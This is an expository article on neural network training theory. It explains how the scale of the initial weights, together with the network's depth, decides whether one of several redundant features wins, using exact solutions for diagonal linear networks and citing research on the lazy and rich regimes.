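# How the scale of a neural network's initial weights decides whether one feature wins or many are kept

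## Lazy and rich training, and what it means for a feature to win

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The weights start at random values multiplied by a number α, the initialization scale, so a small α means they start near zero. Training examples often contain several features, which are properties that predict the label and that the network can learn to use. α helps decide whether the trained network relies on one feature or several. When two layers of weights multiply each other, a small α tends to make the stronger feature win more reliably, but with three or more layers, it can leave which feature wins to chance.

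Suppose every triangle in a set of training images is red and every square is blue. A network can sort these images perfectly by either colour or shape. The two methods give different answers for a blue triangle, and the training labels do not determine which is right. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built image sets of this kind and trained two standard image classifiers on them. They then fitted a simple linear decoder to each network's internal activity to test which features it could recover. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the decoder recovered colour from AlexNet almost without error. It recovered shape considerably less well, and in some layers less well than from an untrained network. When shape and texture both predicted the label perfectly, the decoder recovered shape better than texture. In both cases, the feature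 it recovered better was the one that was already easier to decode before training. A decoder measures what a network represents, which is only indirect evidence of how the network would label the blue triangle.

### Gradient descent, residuals and seeds

Gradient descent is the usual training procedure. At each step a computer works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x with weights θ, and y for the label. The difference r = y − f(x; θ) is the residual, the part of the label that the network does not yet predict. For squared error and very small steps (a limit known as gradient flow), the weights change at the rate

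dθ/dt = Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ),

where the sum runs over the training examples and ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each weight.

The residual multiplies every term in that sum, so the growth of every feature depends on the same residual. A feature that grows quickly slows the growth of any other feature that predicts the same part of the label. When the residual reaches zero, all the weights stop changing.

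Weights start at random values to avoid two problems. If two layers of weights multiply each other and both start at zero, the gradient is also zero and the weights never change. If all the neurons in a layer start as exact copies, they receive identical updates and remain copies. The computer generates the random values from a number called the seed, so two runs on the same data with different seeds start from different weights and may reach different solutions.

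### The two regimes

In the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime, the weights barely move during training and the network acts as a linear model on features fixed at the start. In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, the weights move far from their starting values and the internal features change.

A model small enough to work out by hand shows both lazy and rich training. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues studied a linear predictor whose coefficient on each input is u² − v², with u and v both starting at α, so that the initial output is zero. Take one input, x = 1, with label y = 1. Gradient flow keeps the product uv constant, so α determines which u and v training reaches when it fits the label. With α = 10, training stops at u ≈ 10.025 and v ≈ 9.975, a change of about 0.25% in each. With α = 0.1, training reaches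 the same prediction, but u grows tenfold to about 1 and v shrinks to about 0.01.

The lazy case has a standard mathematical description, the first-order expansion of the network around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x. The sensitivities ∇f(x; θ₀) are fixed features, and training only changes how much each contributes. For any smooth model, this approximation is good at the beginning of training. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) coined the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the approximation stays good until the end.

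They traced laziness to scale. Multiply a model's output by a constant c, and suppose that the output starts at zero. To fit labels of ordinary size, c·f has to change by about 1, so f has to change by only about 1/c. The sensitivities of f do not depend on c, so the weights need to move a distance of only about 1/c. The error of a first-order expansion grows with the square of the distance moved, which makes it about 1/c² in f and, after multiplication by c, about 1/c in the output. A large c therefore makes the linear description accurate. Chizat and colleagues proved these rates for any fixed training time. For squared error they also gave a rough test that applies to any smooth model. Training is lazy when

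‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖∇²f₀‖ / ‖∇f₀‖² ≪ 1,

that is, when the distance to the labels times the curvature of the model is small compared with its squared sensitivity, all measured at the start.

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a ReLU network with L layers and no additive bias terms, multiplying every weight by α multiplies the output by α^L. Chizat and colleagues showed that for such models, scaling up the initial weights by α acts like scaling up the output by c = α^L. A large α therefore leads to lazy training, provided that the initial output does not grow with it. Researchers often ensure this by pairing each neuron with a copy of opposite sign; v serves the same purpose in the small model above.

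A second object describes how training on one example changes the output on another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the quantity

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ),

now known as the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Kunin (2025), in *An Introduction to the Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, describes it as the effect that one gradient step on x′ has on the output at x. Under gradient flow with squared error, the output at any input changes at the rate Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ. In the rich regime K changes along with the weights. In the lazy regime it keeps its starting value, and the equation becomes linear and solvable: the residual splits into separate patterns, each of which decays exponentially at its own fixed rate. For the single input of the small model, K equals 4(u² + v²). With α = 10 it stays at about 800 throughout training, while with α = 0.1 it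 climbs from 0.08 to about 4.

Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to imitate another that had only three hidden neurons. When the starting weights were small, the neurons turned until they lined up with the three target directions. When the starting weights were large, the network fitted the training data with hardly any movement, and in a 100-dimensional version its error on new data rose with the starting scale. They also trained a widened version of the image network VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when they forced it to be lazy. That gap overstates what feature learning contributes, because the lazy network reached only 61.0% even on its training images, and Chizat and colleagues attribute such low training accuracy to a badly conditioned linear problem. Rich training is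 not always better. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) found in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* that fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, whereas convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better in the rich one.

Width also affects whether training is lazy or rich. Jacot and colleagues proved that, with the usual scaling of weights, the NTK stays fixed during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that dividing the final layer by the width, instead of by its square root as usual, restores feature learning. In line with this, Geiger and colleagues found that the output scale at which training turns lazy is proportional to one over the square root of the width. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024)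 shows that requiring stable training leaves wide networks with a single free "richness" setting, and that at finite width behaviour changes smoothly as this setting varies. Unequal scales in different layers also shift the regime. Whether a value such as α = 0.1 gives lazy or rich training therefore depends on the network.

### Sharing, sequence and exclusion

Two features are redundant if they predict the same part of the label, so learning one leaves nothing for the other to explain. Discussions of feature competition often conflate three outcomes, only one of which is a win in the full sense.

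Features can share the prediction in a fixed proportion throughout training. Take a linear model with labels +1 and −1 and two features that always carry the sign of the label, one of size 1 and one of size 0.8. If both coefficients start at zero, the same residual drives them, and they grow in the ratio 1 to 0.8. A feature's contribution is its coefficient times its size, so the contributions are in the ratio 1 to 0.64, or 61% and 39% of the prediction. This is the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and Woodworth and colleagues proved that their model approaches it as α grows. As α goes to zero, their model approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which in this example uses only the larger feature.

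Features may instead be learned one after another, as is typical of rich training when each feature explains a different part of the label. The standard example is the deep linear network, a stack of layers with no activation functions between them. Simon and colleagues review a 2014 result by Saxe and colleagues showing that these networks learn the components of a task in order of strength. When the starting weights are small, the error shows long plateaus with sudden drops between them, because a weight's growth depends on the size of the weights it multiplies and is very slow near zero. The second feature is still learned eventually because learning the first doesn't reduce the part of the residual that the second explains.

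One feature can exclude others only if they are redundant, so that learning it uses up the residual before the others have grown and they stay small. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, shows this with eight neurons that start with identical functions and learn a single target feature. If the neurons also divide their size between input and output weights in the same way, all eight learn the feature and each keeps one eighth of it. If one neuron has the larger share in its output weight and the other seven have the larger share in their input weights, that neuron learns the whole feature and the contributions of the rest fall to zero. The proof concerns neurons and assumes Gaussian inputs and a limited starting angle, but the reasoning also applies to features of the data. Wang points out that an early lead excludes the slower neurons only because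 the leader shrinks the residual exponentially, which limits how far they can still turn toward the target. Otherwise they could eventually take a share. Both versions of the network end up computing the same function, so their accuracy is the same on any test.

Sequential learning, exclusion and a lopsided share are easy to confuse from a single measurement. Sequential learning looks like exclusion if training stops at the first plateau, and so does a very lopsided share. Telling them apart requires training past any plateau until the error stops falling, then checking whether the missing feature could explain any of the remaining residual. "Winner-take-all" is best reserved for the case in which one of several redundant features supplies nearly all of the trained network's prediction.

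### One winner, or the same winner every time

Even a complete victory in one run says little about the next. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a task that includes addition on a clock face. Each hidden neuron starts with its weights spread over many wave-like patterns, the group's irreducible representations, and ends with essentially one. The winner is whichever pattern happened to be largest at the start, and under a uniform random initialization every non-trivial pattern has the same chance. Exclusion within the neuron is total, yet the identity of the winner is pure luck. (A network with many neurons can still hold many patterns, since each neuron runs its own lottery.)

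The starting scale can also affect which algorithm a whole network learns. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, to sort lists of 16 distinct integers. The networks had two attention layers, the parts that look up other items in the list, although one is enough for the task. All the networks they compared sorted perfectly at the training length. Those that did not need the second attention layer failed on longer lists, while those that needed both layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly. When the order of the data was fixed and both layers started at the same scale, 26 of 100 seeds produced the solution that works on longer lists. Small changes in the balance between the layers' starting scales moved that share to 0% or 100%.

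The overall scale also mattered, but its effect was less regular. At very large scales, nearly every seed gave the one-layer solution, while at intermediate scales the favoured solution changed from one scale to the next. For very small scales, Gatmiry and colleagues report an even split in their text but nearly all one-layer solutions in a figure caption. The failure on longer lists occurred only in networks with one attention head per layer, and disappeared when they gave each layer two.

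A win is deterministic if the same feature wins for nearly every random draw of the starting weights. A solution that appears on 74% of seeds is therefore not a deterministic win, even if it takes over completely in those runs. Showing that a win is deterministic requires testing many seeds. Hermann and Lampinen kept the starting weights fixed across their experiments, so their results show that colour beat shape, but not how often it would do so from other starting weights. Geiger and colleagues found that the outputs of networks trained from different seeds become more similar as the networks get wider, in both the lazy and rich regimes. However, they measured the output as a whole and did not track which of two rival features won.

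### Signal strength and advantage

Whether a win is deterministic depends first on how unequal the features are. At the start of training from small weights the output is close to zero, so the residual is simply the label. The push on a feature is then the average of the feature times the label, which for labels of ±1 and a feature centred on zero equals the feature's size times its correlation with the label. This product is the feature's signal strength, a. If feature 1 is the stronger, its advantage is

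δ = 1 − a₂/a₁,

the fraction by which the weaker signal falls short. A tie has δ = 0. The features of size 1 and 0.8 in the earlier example correlate perfectly with the label, so there δ = 0.2.

Signal strength combines two properties, a feature's size and its correlation with the label, that a user of the network may want to consider separately. A feature of size 2 with correlation 0.5 has a = 1, while a feature of size 1 with correlation 0.9 has a = 0.9. The first is stronger, with δ = 0.1, although it predicts the label much less reliably. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call the two properties predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the label) and availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They criticise an earlier measure of feature strength for confounding the two.

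Their experiments varied the two separately. One feature predicted the label 90% of the time. A second, the shortcut, predicted it 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude in the input. Networks with ReLU activations relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would, and this bias grew with depth. Linear models showed comparatively little of it, so the initial gradient on a feature does not alone determine how much the trained model will use that feature.

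Besides amplitude, Hermann and colleagues' measure of availability counts how much nonlinear computation a network needs to recover a feature. For a feature that needs a lot of it, the relevant size is therefore its size in the network's own early activity. Availability is also hard to measure separately from a feature's correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose when its correlation with the true label rose. The product of the two is still useful when training starts from near-zero weights, because the initial gradient depends only on that product. However, the stronger feature that wins is not necessarily the more reliable one.

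For every model of feature competition, we can ask how large δ must be before the win is deterministic, and how that threshold depends on α. Multiplying all the starting weights by α leaves their ratios unchanged. If a random draw gives the weaker feature a threefold head start at α = 1, it gives the same threefold head start at α = 0.001. But with a smaller α, the weights have to grow further before the residual runs out, so a difference in signal strength has more time to overturn a difference in starting size. For their two-layer model, Woodworth and colleagues found that the relative sizes of the starting weights affect the solution when α is very large and stop mattering as α goes to zero. However, their guarantee of coming close to that limit requires an exponentially small α.

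## Two redundant features in a two-layer network that can be solved exactly

The small model of the previous section had one input. With two inputs that predict the same label it becomes the simplest network in which features compete, and it still has an exact solution. Its output is

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²,

and uᵢ and vᵢ both start at αᵢ. Researchers call this a diagonal linear network. In its two-layer form, each input feeds a single hidden unit, and the coefficient on that input is the product of the unit's input weight and output weight. Woodworth and colleagues showed that if these two weights start with the same magnitude, they keep the same magnitude throughout training. One squared weight can therefore stand in for the pair.

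Suppose that both features always carry the sign of the label and have sizes a₁ and a₂. Their correlation with the label is perfect, so the sizes are also the signal strengths. Let feature 1 be the stronger. Every training example then imposes the same condition,

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ = 1.

The contribution of feature i is cᵢ = aᵢwᵢ. The two contributions add up to 1 at the end of training, so each one is that feature's share of the prediction. This one equation has two unknowns, so the data don't determine the split between the features.

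### The solution under gradient flow

Since all the examples impose the same condition, it is enough to train on one example with inputs a₁ and a₂ and label 1. The residual is r = 1 − a₁w₁ − a₂w₂. The output changes by 2aᵢuᵢ for each unit of change in uᵢ, and by −2aᵢvᵢ for each unit of change in vᵢ, so gradient flow gives

duᵢ/dt = 2aᵢ r uᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = −2aᵢ r vᵢ.

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size. Let R(t) be the residual added up over time, that is, the area under the curve of r from the start of training to time t. The equations then have the solution

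uᵢ = αᵢ exp(2aᵢR) and vᵢ = αᵢ exp(−2aᵢR).

Squaring both and subtracting gives wᵢ = αᵢ²[exp(4aᵢR) − exp(−4aᵢR)]. The hyperbolic sine is defined as sinh z = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2, so with μ = 4R this becomes

wᵢ = 2αᵢ² sinh(aᵢμ).

Both features have the same μ because the same residual drives them. Its final value follows from the condition that the network fits the label:

2α₁²a₁ sinh(a₁μ) + 2α₂²a₂ sinh(a₂μ) = 1.

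The left-hand side increases with μ, so exactly one value of μ satisfies the equation. Woodworth and colleagues derived the same formula for any number of features and examples. Each example then has its own accumulated residual, and the argument of sinh is a weighted sum of these residuals.

Dividing one contribution by the other gives the odds in favour of the stronger feature:

c₁/c₂ = (α₁²/α₂²) · (a₁/a₂) · sinh(a₁μ)/sinh(a₂μ).

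The starting weights enter directly through the ratio α₁²/α₂² and indirectly through μ, which has to be larger when the starting weights are smaller.

### A fixed split at large α, an exponential gap at small α

When α is large, a small μ is enough to fit the label. Since sinh z ≈ z for small z, the odds become (α₁²/α₂²)(a₁/a₂)². If α₁ = α₂, the contributions are in the ratio a₁² to a₂². This ratio is fixed, as in an ordinary linear model, so neither feature's share grows at the other's expense.

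When α is small, μ has to be large, and sinh z is then close to eᶻ/2. The odds become

c₁/c₂ ≈ (α₁²/α₂²) · (a₁/a₂) · exp((a₁ − a₂)μ).

The difference in signal strength now sits in an exponent. Each feature grows like compound interest, and the stronger one has the higher rate.

With a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.9 (so δ = 0.1) and equal starts, the exact formula gives the stronger feature about 55% of the prediction at α = 1 or more. Its share is 63% at α = 0.1, 73% at 0.01, 87% at 0.0001 and 98% at 10⁻⁸. For small α and equal starts, the ratio of the stronger feature's share to the weaker's is roughly α^(−2δ)/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.1, making the starting weights a hundred times smaller multiplies this ratio by only about 2.5, so a feature that is 10% stronger supplies nearly all of the prediction only when the starting weights are very small.

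### The advantage needed to overcome a head start

Equal starts are a special case. If the weaker feature instead starts with α₂² four times as large as α₁², its weights are twice as large. Both coefficients still start at zero, because uᵢ² and vᵢ² cancel, but the weaker feature's coefficient begins to move faster than it would from an equal start. How large must δ be for the stronger feature still to reach a 90% share?

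The threshold is 0.35 at α₁ = 0.01, and it falls to 0.18 at α₁ = 0.0001 and 0.09 at α₁ = 10⁻⁸. In the limit of large α it is 0.83, so the stronger feature would need six times the signal strength of its rival. The table lists these thresholds alongside those for equal starts. Its last column gives the outcome for random starts, which the next subsection explains.

| α | Share of stronger feature (δ = 0.1, equal starts) | δ needed for a 90% share, equal starts | δ needed for a 90% share, weaker feature has four times the α² | Seeds on which the weaker feature leads (δ = 0.1) |
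|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 55% | 0.67 | 0.83 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 0.21 | 0.35 | 34% |
| 0.0001 | 87% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 22% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 98% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 8% |

Each of the last two rows squares the α of the row above it, and each squaring roughly halves the threshold. Solving the small-α formula for δ shows why. If h is the weaker feature's head start in α², and the target odds are 9 to 1, then

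δ ≈ ln(9h) / ln(1/α²),

apart from small corrections. The threshold shrinks only as 1/log(1/α). With the fourfold head start, an advantage of 1% would be enough for a 90% share only if α were below 10⁻⁷⁷.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, describe the same competition in terms of distance and speed. While the weights are close to zero, the residual hardly changes, so each feature grows at a steady speed set by its correlation with the residual. The network learns whichever feature first covers the distance from its starting size to ordinary size. In a two-layer network, growth is exponential, so the distance is logarithmic. For a feature that starts at α it is ln(1/α²), which is 9.2 at α = 0.01, 18.4 at 0.0001 and 36.8 at 10⁻⁸. A fourfold head start shortens the distance by ln 4, or 1.4, whatever the value of α, which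 is 15% of the distance at α = 0.01 but under 4% at 10⁻⁸. The other feature can cancel this head start by growing faster by about the same percentage. By the exact formula, each feature supplies half the prediction at δ = 0.14, 0.07 and 0.04 for these three values of α.

This view also shows how α affects training time. The residual stays near 1 during the initial plateau, so the plateau lasts about μ/4 units of time. Squaring α therefore doubles the length of the plateau as well as halving the threshold. At depth two, the plateau's length grows only as log(1/α), but Zhao and colleagues found that it grows as 1/α in three-layer networks.

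A head start fades as α shrinks, but an advantage built into the architecture persists at any α, as a difference in signal strength does. Zhao and colleagues proved their result for a wider class of two-layer networks, in which each coefficient can be a different function of its own weights. How fast a feature grows then also depends on how sharply that function curves at zero. As the starting weights approach zero, training selects the solution that fits the data with the smallest weighted sum of absolute coefficients, where the curvatures set the weights in the sum. In one of their examples with four features, halving the first feature's weight in this sum changed the selected pair from the third and fourth features to the first and fourth.

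Their theory holds in the limit as the starting weights approach zero, which they acknowledge is impractical. To approximate this limit in a simulation, they started the network at a scale of 10⁻⁶⁰ and used high-precision arithmetic.

### Random starting weights

To test whether the stronger feature always wins when the initial weights are random, let αᵢ = α|gᵢ|, where g₁ and g₂ are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. The weights uᵢ and vᵢ of each feature use the same draw, so the output still starts at zero. An upset is a run in which the weaker feature ends up contributing more than half of the prediction.

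With δ = 0.1, upsets happen on 47% of seeds in the limit of large α, close to chance. They happen on 34% of seeds at α = 0.01, 22% at 0.0001 and 8% at 10⁻⁸. These figures account for μ varying between seeds. Holding μ fixed across seeds gives slightly higher rates at the two smallest scales, about 24% and 10%.

Even at α = 10⁻⁸, a feature with a 10% advantage does not always win, although with equal starts it would take 98% of the prediction. This is because a Gaussian draw falls within 0.1 of zero 8% of the time, which cuts that feature's α² by a factor of at least 100. Once α is small, the fraction of seeds in which the weaker feature wins falls in proportion to α^(δ/(1−δ)). For δ = 0.1 the exponent is 1/9, so lowering that fraction to 1% requires an α of about 10⁻¹⁶. For δ = 0.5, where one feature has twice the signal strength of the other, the exponent is 1, and an α of 0.01 already lowers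 the fraction to about 0.6%.

### The L1 and L2 limits

Woodworth and colleagues showed that gradient flow in the same model reaches the coefficients with the lowest total penalty among all those that fit the data, where the penalty on coefficient wᵢ has slope arcsinh(wᵢ/2αᵢ²). In the two-feature model, minimising the total penalty under the condition a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ = 1 makes each slope equal to aᵢμ, which rearranges to the sinh formula.

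For large α the cost is close to wᵢ²/(4αᵢ²), and with equal starts the solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients (the L2 solution). For small α the cost is close to

|wᵢ| · [ln(1/αᵢ²) + ln|wᵢ| − 1].

As α shrinks, the first term in the brackets dominates and becomes nearly equal for all features. The total penalty is then proportional to the sum of absolute coefficients (the L1 norm), and the solution approaches the one with the smallest L1 norm. Unequal starting weights change the first term by a fixed amount, which matters less as the term grows. This explains the finding that the relative sizes of the starting weights stop mattering in the small-α limit. The error shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/α²), the same slow rate as the thresholds in the table.

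Woodworth and colleagues' theorem gives a value of α small enough to bring the L1 norm close to its minimum, but the norm is a poor guide to which of two similar features has won. With δ = 0.1, the norm is only 11% above its minimum when the weaker feature makes the entire prediction, and 1.1% above when the stronger feature has a 90% share. To guarantee a norm within 1.1% of the minimum, the theorem requires an α below about 10⁻⁷⁸, whereas the formula for equal starts shows that 3 × 10⁻⁵ is enough here. The theorem's condition is so much stricter because it has to cover every data set, and they also showed that some problems with many features do need an exponentially small α. Coming close to the L2 solution is far easier, since a moderately large α is enough.

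One experiment used a regression problem in which only a few of many inputs affected the label. The number of examples needed to find these inputs grows with the logarithm of the total number of inputs for the L1 solution, but in proportion to that total for the L2 solution. With barely enough examples for the L1 solution to succeed, the initial scale α had to be extremely small. With slightly more examples, a much larger α worked. This may be because extra examples make the irrelevant inputs less redundant with the relevant ones, so the network no longer needs a long plateau to separate them.

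Ordinary networks seem to operate between the two limits. Woodworth and colleagues trained ReLU networks on several tasks after multiplying standard initial weights by α. On the MNIST handwritten digits, test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. In all their experiments, the standard scale, α = 1, was just outside the lazy regime. α in a ReLU network is not directly comparable with α in the diagonal model, but these results give little reason to expect standard initialization to be close to the small-α limit.

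### Unequal layers

Treating each coefficient as a difference of squares assumes that the two layers start at the same scale. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, removed this assumption. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the starting input and output weights of the hidden unit for feature i, and give each unit a partner of opposite sign so that the output starts at zero. Their result is equivalent to

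wᵢ = (pᵢ² + qᵢ²) sinh(aᵢμ).

The average of the two squared weights replaces αᵢ², so a small product pᵢqᵢ is not enough for rich training. If both layers start at 0.01, the product is 0.0001 and a feature with δ = 0.1 gets the 73% share calculated above. If one layer starts at 1 and the other at 0.0001, the product is the same but the share is only 55%, as in the lazy regime. Azulay and colleagues confirmed the effect in simulations with 100 training examples and 1,000 inputs, of which five mattered. When the layers' initial weights were very unequal, networks tended toward the lazy solution, or one between lazy and rich, even at very small overall scales.

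A feature can also get a head start when its unit's starting weights differ between the two layers. Weights of 0.005 and 0.02 have the same product as two weights of 0.01, but their average square is about twice as large. If only the weaker feature's unit starts this way, that feature gets roughly a twofold head start.

The formula also shows that the upset rates depend on how the starting weights are drawn. If pᵢ and qᵢ are independent Gaussian draws, a feature is badly handicapped only if both are near zero. With δ = 0.1, the upset rate is then about 11% at α = 0.0001 and 2% at 10⁻⁸, compared with 22% and 8% when one draw sets both.

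Width has a similar averaging effect. If several hidden units serve the same feature, they all grow by the same factor, and the feature's effective starting size is the sum over its units. Under independent draws with δ = 0.1 in the large-α limit, the weaker feature ends up ahead in 45% of seeds with one unit per feature, but in only about 7% with 100. Even with 100 units, the stronger feature's typical share is still only 55%. Adding units also increases the total starting size, so a wider network needs smaller individual weights to stay in the rich regime. Woodworth and colleagues proved for a closely related model that a wide network can be lazy even when its initial output is close to zero.

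### Long training on a classification loss

With squared error, training stops when the output reaches the label. Classification losses such as cross-entropy approach zero as the output grows in the right direction but never reach it, so the weights keep growing. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, studied diagonal networks under the exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy when the loss is small. In the two-layer case, training for long enough brings the direction of the coefficients to a minimum-L1 solution from any starting scale, even a large one.

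The two-feature model shows why. Let m = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ be the output on an example with label 1, so that the loss is ε = e⁻ᵐ. The loss now replaces the residual in the gradient, and the sinh formula still holds. The contributions add up to m instead of 1, and m keeps growing. Dividing them by m gives the same shares as squared error with a starting scale of α/√m, so continued training acts like reducing α.

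The reduction is very slow because m = ln(1/ε) grows only logarithmically as the loss falls. With δ = 0.1 and equal starts at α = 1, the stronger feature has a 59% share at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 55% under squared error. Its share reaches 90% only when the loss is around 10 to the power of minus 590 million. With equal starts at α = 0.01, its share at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ is 79%, compared with 73% under squared error.

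Moroshko and colleagues found similarly extreme losses in a problem with three training examples. Starting from α = 100, the network had to reach a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ before it noticeably left the lazy regime. Starting from α = 1, it needed a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴ to come close to the L1 solution. They proved that at depth two the boundary of the lazy regime lies where ln(1/ε) is of the same order as α², as the substitution α/√m suggests. The starting scale therefore still matters for realistic training times, even though in principle it doesn't affect whether training eventually reaches an L1 solution.

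### Finite step sizes

Gradient flow assumes infinitely small steps. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) proves that, for two-layer and deeper networks, gradient descent converges to nearly the same kind of solution, even when each step uses a random batch of examples. The deviation shrinks in proportion to the step size. Earlier results for deep diagonal networks needed exponentially small steps.

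In the two-feature model, larger steps slightly reduce the stronger feature's advantage. During the plateau, a step of size η multiplies uᵢ by 1 + 2ηaᵢ. With η = 0.1, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.9, the factors are 1.2 and 1.18. The logarithm of the second factor is 9.2% smaller than that of the first, so the stronger feature's effective advantage is 9.2% instead of 10%. With η = 0.01, the effective advantage is 9.9%.

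When the steps are large enough to make the weights oscillate, the result is harder to predict. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) separates two effects of the step size, the gain and the drift. The gain lowers the effective starting scale most for the features with the largest gradients, so it tends to handicap strong features. The drift is a directional shift that can either add to this handicap or offset it. It builds up early in training and largely cancels out once the gradients alternate in sign, while the gain can keep growing. In a small example, a learning rate of 0.3, which was too small to cause oscillation, gave a solution that used fewer features than the solution at 0.4. The paper also reports cases in which large steps helped the network find the solution with few features, so a high learning rate does not always lead the network to use more features.

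### An exact tie

If a₁ = a₂, the sinh terms in the odds cancel and leave

c₁/c₂ = α₁²/α₂².

This holds at every moment of training and for every α. If one feature starts with four times the other's α², it supplies 80% of the prediction whether α is 10 or 10⁻⁸. A two-layer diagonal network therefore preserves the starting ratio between tied features.

The result can still look like winner-take-all. With one Gaussian draw per feature, one of two tied features supplies at least 90% of the prediction on 41% of seeds. This imbalance comes only from the random draw. Each feature is equally likely to dominate, and changing α doesn't affect how often this happens.

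The L1 norm cannot break a tie either, because every split between the two features with nonnegative coefficients has the same norm. The starting weights then determine the solution even in the limit. *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization* (2023) shows that when all the weights start at the same sufficiently small α, gradient flow comes arbitrarily close to one particular minimum-L1 solution. For two tied features, that solution is the even split. Moroshko and colleagues observed that under the exponential loss, training on a data set with more than one L1 solution always approached one of them, but which one depended on the initialization.

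Nearly tied features behave almost like exactly tied ones at any practical initialization scale. With δ = 0.01 and α = 10⁻⁸, training multiplies the starting odds by less than 1.5 in total. Most seeds give one feature a larger head start than that, so the random initialization usually decides which feature leads. At depth two, the initialization does not also make that lead grow, because each weight's percentage growth rate does not depend on its size. With three or more multiplied layers, larger weights grow at a higher percentage rate, so the gap widens.

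## Parallel pathways: how depth lets a small head start decide

A third layer of weights changes what a head start does. Let each of two redundant features feed its own chain of L multiplied weights, and suppose that all the weights in chain i start at the same positive value uᵢ(0). They then receive identical updates and stay equal, so one number uᵢ describes the whole chain. Researchers call such a chain balanced. On an example with label 1, the output is

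f = a₁u₁^L + a₂u₂^L,

where a₁ and a₂ are the signal strengths and feature 1 is the stronger. When the starting weights are small, the initial output is close to zero, so the chains don't need partners of opposite sign.

### The winning condition

The output changes by aᵢuᵢ^(L−1) for each unit of change in any one weight of chain i. Gradient flow therefore gives

duᵢ/dt = aᵢ r uᵢ^(L−1),

where r is the residual. Dividing by uᵢ gives the percentage growth rate, aᵢ r uᵢ^(L−2), which rises with the size of the weight when L is three or more.

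For L of three or more, the quantity 1/uᵢ^(L−2) falls at the rate (L−2)aᵢr. If R is again the residual added up over time, the solution is

1/uᵢ^(L−2) = 1/uᵢ(0)^(L−2) − (L−2)aᵢR.

With small starting weights, the right-hand side starts very large and falls in proportion to R. The chain reaches ordinary size when the right-hand side has almost reached zero, at R ≈ 1/[(L−2)aᵢuᵢ(0)^(L−2)]. Both chains have the same R, so the chain that needs the smaller R gets there first. Feature 1 wins if

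a₁u₁(0)^(L−2) > a₂u₂(0)^(L−2).

The winner then fits the label, so the residual vanishes, R stops growing, and the loser's weights stop growing too. If the loser's side of the inequality is a fraction ρ of the winner's, the loser's weights end at about uᵢ(0)/(1−ρ)^(1/(L−2)). With L = 3 and ρ = 0.9, that is ten times their starting size.

Multiplying all the starting weights by α multiplies both sides of the condition by α^(L−2), which cancels. A smaller α therefore doesn't lower the advantage the stronger feature needs. It only leaves the losing feature closer to zero, because that feature's final weights are proportional to α. If the weaker feature's weights start twice as large as the stronger one's, the stronger feature needs twice the weaker one's signal strength at L = 3 (δ = 0.5) and four times at L = 4 (δ = 0.75).

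The table gives the advantage δ needed for the stronger feature to supply 90% of the prediction. α is the starting value of the stronger feature's weights, and the two-layer columns repeat the thresholds from the earlier model.

| α | Two layers, equal starts | Three layers, equal starts | Two layers, weaker feature's weights twice as large | Three layers, same head start | Four layers, same head start |
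|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.011 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.0001 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.06 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

When both features start exactly equal, depth helps the stronger one. At α = 0.01, it needs an advantage of about 1% to reach a 90% share with three layers, compared with an advantage of 21% with two. If the weaker feature has a twofold head start, the stronger one needs a larger advantage with three layers than with two. As α shrinks, the advantage needed with two layers keeps falling, while the advantage needed with three settles at 0.5.

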